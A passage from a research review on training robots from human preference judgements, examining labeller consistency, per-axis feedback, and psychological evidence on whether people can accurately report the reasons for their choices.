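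The calculation is approximate because participants could also call a pair a tie, so two answers that don't match the preference may also differ from each other. If such answers are split equally between the two other options, agreement is p² + (1 − p)² / 2, and p rises slightly to 0.89.

Differences in difficulty matter more. If half the pairs are so clear that people always answer them the same way, an overall consistency of 0.79 means that p is only 0.70 for the other half, and the average p is 0.85. In the most extreme case, people always answer 58 percent of pairs the same way and guess on the rest, which makes the average 0.79. The 0.88 could also be too high because the repeats came in the same session, and some people may have remembered their choices. It is best to treat 0.88 as an upper bound under this model. The estimate is also uncertain because the group was small. The 95 percent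 confidence interval for consistency runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, which corresponds to p between 0.83 and 0.92.

The highest agreement researchers can expect is lower when they compare two answers from the same person, because both can contain errors. Suppose a program asks someone about speed, safety and smoothness and uses the answers to predict which clip they prefer overall. If the prediction and the person's overall choice each match their stable preference 88 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the two will agree in only 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 percent, of cases. A researcher who expected 100 percent might conclude that the three features had failed to explain a fifth of the choices, even though they predicted the choices as well as the person's own repeated answers could.

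### Why the FARPLS group was more consistent

The groups differed in more than the charts. FARPLS also chose the order of the pairs, starting with clips that differed widely to show people the range of the robot's behaviour. After each repeated pair, it displayed a message that either praised the person for being careful or asked whether they were tired. These messages may have made people concentrate harder or try to remember their answers. Lyu and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from highlighting features. The pilot by Basu and colleagues leaves the same uncertainty about the effect of feature questions.

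Even if the charts did make people more consistent, their answers may not have come closer to what they want. FARPLS chooses which feature to highlight by how far each clip is from the average of the whole set, so a repeated pair has the same highlights. Anyone who simply went by the highlighted feature would be very consistent. A chart of power usage might show people something they care about, or it might just give them an easy way to decide.

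Researchers could find out by training a separate robot on each kind of answer and asking people which robot they prefer, as Basu and colleagues did with cars. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model.

There is better evidence that people using the ordinary interface missed some features. After the session, Lyu and colleagues went through 11 features with the 21 participants who used it and counted how many had overlooked each one.

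| Feature | People who overlooked it (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| Power usage | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Orientation | 8 |
| Speed, speed smoothness, grasp position | 7 each |
| Path length, time | 6 each |
| Distance, trajectory smoothness | 2 each |
| Collision | 0 |

Power usage and contact force can't be seen in a video. People overlooked about two of the other nine features on average, and a third of them had not noticed speed. They had given a neutral answer when asked whether they might have missed details, so they did not seem to know how much they had missed.

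These results fit the explanation in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people may leave out a feature because they overlooked it, not because they don't care about it.

### Repeated answers in newer studies

Few robot studies repeat any of their questions. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, a study of robots moving among people indoors. They showed people top-down videos of a robot with a description of its task, and asked them to rate each trajectory on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Everyone was meant to answer the same 15 control questions, five of them twice.

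Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, the researchers dropped eight, nearly a quarter, because their two sets of answers barely agreed. These eight scored below 0.1 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues point out, however, that with only five repeated questions, one or two odd answers can make a careful person look unreliable.

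They also dropped six people whose ratings differed too much from the group's average. This makes sense when the goal is a shared standard of good robot behaviour, but it can remove people with consistent but unusual preferences. Those people are as important as anyone else when a robot is supposed to learn what one particular person wants.

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, keep such differences. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and, for each one, picked any number of the five possible robot actions they would prefer. Twenty scenes appeared twice without being marked as repeats. The researchers count how many of a person's decisions to pick or not pick an action stayed the same the second time, and give more consistent people more weight when averaging the results.

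This weighting reduces the influence of inconsistent people less than it seems to. People picked 2.24 of the five actions on average, so someone who picked at random at that rate would make the same decision about an action about half the time (0.448² + 0.552² = 0.505) and get about half the weight of someone who was perfectly consistent. The study is also about what a robot should do, such as whether to offer help, and people may have firmer views about this than about how a robot arm should move.

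Researchers who study language models repeat questions to test whether people have a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the answers text labellers give are "non-attitudes", given only because someone asked. In data about harmful prompts, removing the least consistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts, so those labellers were not just adding random errors that cancelled out.

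Ghafouri and colleagues also explain that repeat consistency can't detect when people understand the same word differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in what they want. The same could happen with a robot if one person calls a motion "careful" when it is slow and another when the robot keeps its distance.

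### From the main reason to a judgement on every axis

In 2018, Basu and colleagues asked people comparing robot motions which feature was most responsible for their choice. They used comparisons partly because earlier research had found that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually prefer a more cautious one.

Their program does not require the named feature to favour the chosen car. It uses only the size of the difference between the cars on that feature, so someone could choose car A and name speed as the main reason even if car B had the better speed. The program can therefore learn from a feature answer when the person made a mistake in the comparison, but it cannot detect when a reason contradicts a choice. Basu and colleagues did not measure whether people would name the same feature if they saw a pair again.

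Later studies asked about several features at once. In *AlignDiff* (2023), 100 crowdworkers watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and compared them on a fixed list of attributes. For a hopping robot, they said which clip showed more speed or a higher jump, or whether the two were equal. These questions are about what the person sees, so someone can correctly say that clip A is faster and still prefer clip B because it is slower.

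*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* asks which trajectory people prefer on each axis, and in some cases lets them write the axes themselves. The method trains a single reward model that takes the name of an axis as an input. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two trajectories' scores on that axis. Trajectory A's score on an axis l, such as "hygiene", is a sum over time:

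r(A, l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁ to o₂, l) + … + g(o₁ to o_T, l)

Here o₁ is what the robot's cameras record at the first step, T is the last step, and g scores everything recorded up to a given step. The model can therefore account for earlier events, such as whether the robot touched the toast before it picked up the spatula. If someone says two trajectories are equal on an axis, the program discards that answer.

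The formula adds up scores over time separately for each axis, and the program that controls the robot receives one score per axis in a prompt such as "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, smooth: -0.8". During training, these scores show how well each recorded trajectory did compared with the rest. When the robot is in use, someone enters the scores they want, and the robot tries to produce a motion that matches them.

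### What the toast labels show

The clearest test of letting people name their own axes is a task where the robot moves a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. Annotators compared 295 pairs of trajectories and made about 1,477 axis judgements, or five per pair. They used 41 different labels, which the researchers take as a sign that people naturally use a wide range of criteria.

Much of this variety is in the wording. The 41 labels cover only six topics, and some, such as "plating quality" and "quality of plating", mean the same thing. The three most common topics were plating quality (288 times), hygiene (284) and speed (283). If nobody judged the same topic twice for one pair, each came up in at least 95 percent of the pairs.

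The annotators seem to have applied a short checklist to nearly everything. They wrote down their axes before giving their preferences, so the labels are not explanations of particular choices. This somewhat supports the view that people have lasting criteria, at least within one task. But we can't tell from it which criterion decided any given choice, and for many pairs one of the five may have made no difference.

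### Better robots from axis judgements

The researchers trained robots on four real tasks and compared axis judgements with overall preferences. One version of the overall method used the same number of pairs as the axis method. Another used many more pairs to get a similar number of labels, which meant 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task.

| Task | Who chose the axes | Success with overall preferences, same number of pairs | Success with overall preferences, more pairs | Success with axis preferences |
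|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plating toast | Annotators | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Setting a table | Researchers | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Folding shorts | Descriptions conflict | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | Researchers | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The best of the other methods, which imitated demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, averaged 0.37. The differences are large, though each method had only 20 attempts per task. Annotators also gave axis judgements about 1.85 times as fast as overall preferences, because they could make several judgements after watching two videos once. At that rate, five axis judgements on one pair take about as long as 2.7 overall preferences.

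The cube task inherently favoured the axis method, because the right bowl changed from one attempt to the next and a single overall score can't represent that. Without that task, the axis method still averages 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the overall method with more pairs. But in one simulated task, where the robot put two objects into boxes in a set order, axis preferences reached 0.84 and overall preferences 0.79, a difference well within the margin of error.

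The paper describes the shorts task in two ways. It first lists the task among those whose axes the researchers fixed in advance, but then attributes a change in the labels to annotators writing their own axes. The toast task is the only clear test of annotators naming their own axes, and the researchers reduced those labels to five axes before training the robot.

These results show that axis judgements are very useful for training, but not that an overall preference is a sum of them. The method never predicts overall preferences, and it doesn't need to, because whoever enters the target scores decides how to trade hygiene against speed. The study also measured whether the robot completed the task, not whether the annotators liked how it behaved. Even if a person's liking for a motion depended on how all its parts fit together, answers to "which one plated the toast better?" could still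 be used to train the robot to plate toast.

One of the comparison methods did average the axes' scores into a single reward. It succeeded only 18 percent of the time in the simulated task with two objects. But it also trained the robot differently and gave every axis equal weight, so its low success rate is not good evidence against summing the scores either.

### Criteria that change during labelling

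In the shorts task, most of the annotators' early judgements were about whether each fold had happened. As the robot improved, more were about wrinkles and the final alignment.

The annotators' preferences may have stayed the same even though their stated reasons changed. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature with the largest contribution, meaning its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options. Suppose a completed fold has a weight of 3 and a lack of wrinkles has a weight of 1. In an early pair, one robot completes two more folds than the other and does one point better on wrinkles, so folding contributes 6 and wrinkles contribute 1. Once both robots complete every fold, folding contributes 0 and wrinkles still contribute 1, so the person now names wrinkles.

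The man who stopped worrying about fallen cans had a different reason to change, since he had learned something about the robot. People might also change what they want, or form a preference for the first time as they label. If only the robot has changed, the old labels are still good. If the person has learned something or changed their mind, the robot should give their early labels less weight.

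Researchers could tell the cases apart by showing people some of the early pairs again at the end. If only the robot's behaviour has changed, people should judge the old pairs as they did before, apart from occasional mistakes. If people have become more tolerant of fallen cans, their answers should change mostly in favour of trajectories with fallen cans, whereas careless mistakes should not favour either side.

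Lyu and colleagues repeated some pairs, but they report only how often the answers agreed, not which way they changed. Whenever an answer changes, FARPLS suggests that the person may be tired. Tiredness is probably part of the explanation, since one interview participant called the work "incredibly tedious", but people also have a good reason to answer differently after learning that the robot can recover a fallen can.

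### Do axis judgements add up to the overall preference?

To answer this, researchers need the same people to judge the same pairs of motions both on each axis and overall. They could use some of the pairs to estimate a weight for each axis, then test whether the weighted sum of the axis judgements predicts overall preferences on the rest.

Counting which trajectory wins on each axis would not be enough. In this example, a person's preference is exactly the sum of a speed score and a hygiene score:

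| | A's lead on speed | A's lead on hygiene | Total | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | +3 | −1 | +2 | A |
| Second pair | +1 | −3 | −2 | B |

In both pairs, the person prefers A on speed and B on hygiene, but chooses A in one pair and B in the other. A program given only the answers for each axis could not predict both choices, even though the preference is perfectly additive. Researchers would also have to ask how large each difference is, or estimate it from a reward model's scores.

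They should also report the results separately for pairs in which the axes disagree. If one trajectory is better on every axis, any set of positive weights will predict the choice. Suppose this is true of 60 percent of pairs, and the sum predicts 95 percent of those correctly but only 70 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 85 percent, close to the can study's 88 percent ceiling, even though it did much worse on pairs that involve a trade-off.

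The toast researchers seem to have had much of the data needed to test how well overall preferences agree with axis judgements, since they collected about 1,500 overall preferences for their comparison. They do not report the level of agreement, and no other robot study appears to have published such a test with people's own axis judgements.

The closest published work uses measured features instead. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to grade recordings of real robots from 1 to 10. The researchers also wrote a scoring rule based on task success, smoothness, collisions and time, and adjusted its weights to match experts' rankings of other recordings. They then compared the rule's scores with the experts' average grades on recordings they had not used to adjust the weights. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the recordings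 in the same order.

| Compared with the experts' grades | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Task success alone | 0.53 |
| Measured features, weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| Measured features, weights fitted to expert rankings | 0.90 |
| One expert, compared with the other nine | 0.91 |

A simple rule with the right weights thus ranked the recordings nearly as well as a single expert did. This supports the view that overall judgements have parts, and the gain from 0.78 to 0.90 shows how much the weights matter. A better rule could in principle score well above 0.91, because averaging ten experts removes most of their individual errors, and Liu and colleagues estimate the reliability of the average at 0.99.

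The rule divides a feature's score by a penalty when a relevant collision or failure occurs, so it is also not a plain sum. If the penalty for failure is 2, an improvement in smoothness counts half as much in a failed attempt as in a successful one. An additive preference rules out this kind of interaction between smoothness and success. Liu and colleagues do not test whether a plain sum would have done as well.

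The experts also had instructions to grade by success, smoothness, collisions and efficiency. As in the mushroom study, high agreement may partly show that people can apply the criteria they are given. Without instructions, people judging the same recordings might have cared about other things or weighed these four differently.

People may not judge each axis independently, so their axis judgements also need checking. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) describes three ways for a mobile robot to steer around people who may be looking at their phones. Method B predicts where people will walk, and method C also considers whether they are paying attention. Participants rated each method on several dimensions.

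| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated smoothness | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Rated safety | 4.60 | 4.69 | 5.07 |
| Rated comfort | 4.24 | 4.42 | 4.82 |
| Rated efficiency | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.93 |
| Travel time | 16.8 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 16.9 seconds |

Method B cut jerk, the abruptness of changes in acceleration, to nearly a third of its level in method A, but participants did not rate method B significantly better on any dimension, including smoothness. Method C had the highest average on all four dimensions in the table, even efficiency, although the robot took about the same time with every method.

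People may have used "smooth" to mean something other than low jerk. Some said that method C made it clear which way the robot would move, so people may have been rating that clarity. Or they may have liked method C overall and rated it higher on everything. The study seems to have had only 12 participants, so the pattern in the averages could also be partly due to chance.

If overall liking influences the axis judgements, they will add up to the overall preference simply because each one already reflects it. Researchers could check for this by changing one feature at a time. Making the robot quieter, for example, should not change how people rate its speed.

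## How accurately people report what drove a choice

People who like a motion overall may rate it higher on every axis without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent and acted either warm and enthusiastic or rigid and distrustful of his students. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. But the students who saw the cold interview got the cause backwards. They denied that disliking him had affected their ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

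### Influences people did not notice

In their other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson usually changed one detail for some participants, measured its effect, and asked whether it had influenced them. The best-known result came by accident, in a study of whether smell affects how people judge clothing. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

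In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

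People also named influences that had no effect. In a study of 152 students, some read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and others read the same extract with a passage about the baby's messy crib removed. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact.

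Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgement by working out which cause is plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking up the cause in memory. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to read a woman's application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their judgement. Observers who had not seen the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

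| What readers judged | Correlation between readers' reports and the true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but so did the observers, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. A correct reason is still useful to a robot even if the user worked it out from general knowledge, although an observer could then have supplied it too.

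These correlations compare group averages across only five details. A reader who reacted unusually to the spilled coffee, and correctly reported that reaction, would have lowered the group's apparent accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admit their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate.

### Were the stocking buyers wrong?

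Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking study does not show a lack of self-knowledge. People probably looked at the stockings from left to right. If they followed the rule "prefer this pair unless it is worse than the last one", they would always choose the pair on the far right, because the pairs were identical. People who said they had chosen by quality would be describing their rule correctly, and position would matter only because it set the order. They compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where we wouldn't normally say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

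*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related philosophical argument that researchers have confused introspecting on a decision process with knowing what caused that process. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) suggests that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the answers. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

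Even if these critics are right about self-knowledge, stated reasons could still mislead a robot. Changing the order of the stockings changes how likely someone is to pick a given pair, so position is one cause of the choice. If the person says "this pair has a finer knit", a program that treats this as true will learn from a difference that does not exist. The same could happen when someone compares two nearly identical robot clips and favours the one they watched last.

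### Defending a choice they had not made

The stocking study compares groups, so it can't show what drove any one person's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, people also explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

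People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Even including everyone who later said they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 percent. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped faces. Some people mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features can't have been the reason for their choice.

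Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found it with abstract patterns as well as faces, and people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the method to people who compare written responses to help train language models. An equivalent test with a robot would let someone choose the slow path past the laptop, then replay the fast one as their choice and ask what they liked about it.

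Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason without remembering a real one, but not that they do this when nobody has swapped the picture. They might normally remember their reason and invent one only when the picture in front of them doesn't match their memory. Some people in the 2005 study did give reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. But people give invented reasons as confidently as any others, so a robot can't use a person's confidence to tell which reasons to believe.

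### When to believe a report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of a person's report depends on what they were paying attention to and how soon someone asks about it. In their model, people hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory and can report it reliably then or very soon afterwards. If they never attended to something, or have since forgotten it, they have to infer the answer.

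Ericsson and Simon think that Nisbett and Wilson asked questions that people could not answer from memory. Some questions came too late, and others contained enough background for people to guess. Others required a comparison that people had never made, since someone who has read one version of a story has no memory of how they would have reacted to another. Ericsson and Simon also cite studies with more favourable conditions. In one, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reasons were consistent with the placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, people in such studies were often testing explicit rules, which are easier to report than the reasons for liking a face.

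The two sides disagree less than it might seem, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what they think of it. Under both accounts, someone could know that they were watching the gap between the cup and the laptop, but would probably not know that they tend to favour the clip on the right.

For robot studies, this suggests asking people immediately after each comparison instead of at the end of a session. Asking "What were you looking at when you decided?" may also get a more accurate answer than asking "Why did you choose this one?", because Ericsson and Simon warn that people often have no direct access to their motives. They also say that people can report less about a task once practice has made it automatic, so after several hundred clips a labeller may choose more quickly and have less to say about why.

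### Weights people state and weights they use

Researchers can also check people's reports by estimating how much each attribute affects their judgements and comparing those estimates with what people say. In policy-capturing studies, a person judges many cases, and researchers fit a statistical model to find the attribute weights that best reproduce those judgements. The person also rates how important each attribute was, for example by dividing 100 points among the attributes.

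Early studies found that people were poor at reporting what drove their judgments. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study by Slovic and colleagues in which 13 stockbrokers judged shares. The weights the brokers said they gave each attribute correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. Judges in such studies tended to overstate their use of minor attributes and understate their use of major ones.

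People did better at recognising their weights than at stating them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their picks included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. When the charts showed the weights doctors had stated, the figure was 50 percent.

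In a second study of 30 doctors, the information they chose to look at matched what they said was important, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to, but not how much it changed their decisions. Likewise, a person who says "I was watching the distance" could be telling the truth even if distance rarely decides their choices.

A mismatch can also come from the statistical model. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two reconstructions of the same judgement process, one by a statistical method and one by the person. Suppose a doctor treats high blood pressure and being overweight as interchangeable signs of risk, because real patients often have both. Many studies use made-up patients in whom the two are unrelated. If the doctor relies on one sign for some patients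 and the other sign for others, the model will give each a moderate weight, even though the doctor correctly says that both are very important. The same could happen with someone judging robots, who might use slowness and distance from the laptop interchangeably as signs of caution.

The timing of the question also matters here, as Ericsson and Simon would expect. In a 2006 study that Newell and Shanks describe, people learning a prediction task rated after every prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights.

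John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, avoided the problem of unknown weights by teaching people a formula. Participants estimated the prices of 100 diamonds from their cut, colour, clarity and weight in carats, and saw the correct price after each estimate. The importance weights they then stated gave values close to the correct ones. Like the mushroom study, this shows only that people can learn and describe a rule. For three of the nine people in the first experiment, the stated weights poorly matched their estimates in the last 50 trials. These three may have known how to price a diamond but not realised that their own estimates followed different weights.

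### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know their own preferences. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and how they had combined them, for example by adding up all the attributes or using only one.

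This second question matters because a weighted sum best described the choices of only 40 percent of participants. The others used simpler methods, which most earlier studies had ignored. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting one with what the person said.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
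|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who correctly described how they combined attributes (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results are much better than those for the stockbrokers, and better than experts expected. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the correlation for homes, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44.

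Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard by showing other people all of one participant's choices and paying them according to how accurately they inferred that participant's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own 0.80 and 0.57. So people seem to know something about their choices that others can't work out from the choices alone. They might know it through direct introspection, but they could also remember past choices or know what kind of home they usually like.

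People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves did not predict their accuracy, so a robot could not use such a questionnaire to decide whose reasons to trust.

### Why the results differ

Morris and colleagues gave people nearly ideal conditions for reporting what drove their choices. Every attribute had a name and a value, people had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they made their choices. The two homes in each pair also differed substantially on every attribute. The stocking buyers, by contrast, had no list of attributes, and there was no real difference between the stockings for them to report.

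The studies also tested different things. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people could identify one influence they had no reason to suspect, while Morris and colleagues tested whether people knew the relative importance of nine obvious ones. Someone might correctly report that they cared most about size without noticing that they slightly favoured whichever home appeared on the right. Because the order was random, this would have had little effect on their score in the second study.

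Many studies of robots fall between these extremes. A video clip shows how far the arm stays from the laptop, but does not name distance as an attribute or give its value. The people who overlooked speed in the can study could not have accurately reported how much it influenced their choices, though they might have guessed. Naming the attributes in advance, or showing charts beside the clips, makes the task more like choosing a home.

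### Why simple agreement is weak evidence

The easiest way to check a stated reason is to see whether it is true of the robot clips. Suppose a person gives "faster" as the reason for 40 choices between two motions. If the chosen motion was faster in 36 of them, the reason was true of the clips 90 percent of the time.

But people can nearly always find some way in which the option they chose is better. Suppose someone chooses between two clips by tossing a coin, then looks for a feature that favours the chosen clip. If they consider four unrelated features, each equally likely to favour either clip, the chance that at least one favours the chosen clip is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94 percent. With seven features, as in the driving study, it is more than 99 percent. This person could almost always give a reason that accurately describes the clips, even though none of the features influenced their choice.

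The other 60 comparisons, where the person didn't mention speed, help only a little. If the chosen motion was faster in 54 of them, it was faster 90 percent of the time whether or not the person mentioned speed, so we learn nothing from the mention. If it was faster in only 20, the person was more likely to mention speed when the chosen motion was faster. But that would also happen if they made up their reasons after checking the clips.

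The four cases in which the chosen motion was not faster are more informative, because the person either misjudged the speeds or gave a false reason. Checking stated reasons against the chosen motions can therefore expose some false reasons, but it can't confirm that the others are true. The people who described the dark hair of a woman they had rejected would have passed this kind of check, because she did have dark hair.

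### Three stronger tests

Researchers could train one reward model on a person's early choices and another on the reasons the person gave for them, then test which better predicts the person's later choices. In the policy-capturing studies that made this kind of comparison, weights fitted to people's judgements almost always predicted judgements better than the weights people stated. In one exception, researchers used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made judgements. For 12 of them, the interviews predicted judgements better than fitted weights did.

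A robot can learn from both choices and stated reasons, so researchers should also test a model trained on the two together. For comparison, they could train one model with the reasons shuffled and another with reasons from an observer who sees the clips and the person's choices. If the observer's reasons help just as much, the person's own reasons add no knowledge that only that person has.

With enough varied choices, a reward model can learn the weights without stated reasons, so even perfectly accurate reasons would then add little. Giving reasons may also change a preference, so some of the later comparisons should come from a session in which people aren't asked to give reasons.

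Researchers can test a stated reason by reversing the feature the person named and checking whether the choice reverses too. In the coffee example, suppose the person picks the slow, distant path and says "it stayed farther away". The researchers then swap the distances, so the slow path is near and the fast one is far. If distance decided the choice, the person should now pick the fast path.

Even people who correctly reported the reason for a choice won't always change their answer when the pair is altered to test that reason. In the can study, people gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79 percent of the time. At that rate, they would change their answer 21 percent of the time if nothing had changed, and only 79 percent of the time if their preference had reversed. Researchers should therefore compare how often people change their answers on altered pairs and on exact repeats.

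A reason can also be real without being decisive. Suppose distance adds 2 points to the slow path's lead and speed adds 3. Swapping the distances cuts the lead from 5 to 3 − 2 = 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of choosing the slow path falls from 99 to 73 percent. Distance affected that chance, so it was a causal reason, but the person would usually still choose the slow path. It is best to use many pairs and mix them with others, so that people don't simply try to be consistent with what they have just said.

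**Does changing a feature the person didn't name change their choice?** The researchers now keep the original distances and swap the speeds. If only distance mattered, the person should still choose the path that stays farther from the laptop. The table shows what the two swaps together reveal, ignoring occasional mistakes.

| After swapping the distances | After swapping the speeds | Most likely explanation |
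|---|---|---|
| Choice follows distance | Choice still follows distance | Distance decided the choice, as the person said |
| Choice still follows speed | Choice follows speed | Speed decided it, so the stated reason was wrong or incomplete |
| Same robot chosen | Same robot chosen | Something else decided it, such as noise or the side of the screen |
| Other robot chosen | Other robot chosen | The choice depended on both together, or on the motion as a whole |

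Here "same robot" means the one that was originally slow and distant, with its other features unchanged. Researchers can also swap the two clips between the left and right sides of the screen to test for a position effect like the one with the stockings. The swap takes almost no effort, and it should not change people's choices if they are choosing based on the motion, as they say.

The views of human preference predict different results on these tests. The first two views in the next table both assume that preferences have separate parts. These two views differ only in whether people report those parts correctly.

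| | Adding reasons to earlier choices | Reversing the named feature | Changing an unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons, reported correctly | Improves predictions, especially when there are few choices | Usually reverses the choice | Rarely reverses the choice |
| Separate reasons, reported wrongly | Helps no more than shuffled reasons | Rarely reverses the choice | Reverses it if that feature was the real cause |
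| Preferences for a whole | Helps little | Has effects that depend on the rest of the motion | Can reverse the choice |
| Preferences formed while choosing | Helps most if the questions stay the same | Can reverse the choice, or lead the person to find a new reason for it | Can reverse it by bringing another reason to mind |
| Parts whose weights change | Improves predictions in similar situations | Usually reverses the choice if the situation stays the same | Can reverse it if it changes the situation, as removing a lid does |

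### How much of this applies to robots?

No published robot study appears to have fully run any of these three tests on the reasons people gave for their own preferences. The driving study by Basu and colleagues comes closest to the first test, but the researchers did not test whether the students' reasons predicted their later choices.

Recent studies have some of the parts needed to test whether stated reasons match choices. *CRED* (2026) designs comparisons by considering alternative reward functions and changing the robot's surroundings, but its user study used people's choices to learn rewards, not to check stated reasons. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), language models turned people's stated wishes into rules and weights for a mobile robot. Participants judged the rules and the explanations of the weights, but the robot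 did not act on those weights during the user study. *Asking Smarter Questions* assigned objectives to participants in its user study, so it could not test people's own reasons.

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) offers indirect evidence on the third test. Participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot trajectories in three interfaces. Between any two interfaces, their choices matched only about 70 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, as in the can study. The rest suggests that the way motions are shown affects which one people prefer, and people may not think to mention this influence.

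Evidence from other fields applies only partly to robots. The results for homes suggest that people can say how important features are when they can see and name them, such as a robot's speed, at least if they know in advance what to look for. These results are less informative about features that are hard to describe, such as a slight jerk of the wrist. The jam study is closer to that case because taste is also hard to describe, but it tested whether analysing reasons changed people's ratings, not whether the reasons were correct.

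People judge short robot clips much as they judge faces, quickly and without a list of attributes. But a robot can knock over a cup or come too close to someone's hand, and people would probably notice if researchers swapped a clip like that for a safe one. Choice blindness seems more likely when both robots complete the task and differ only in style. It may be even more common there than with faces, because a motion is over in seconds and the person has to remember it. Researchers could test this by swapping robot clips, which could also show which kinds of difference people remember well enough to explain.

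## When a language model proposes the reasons

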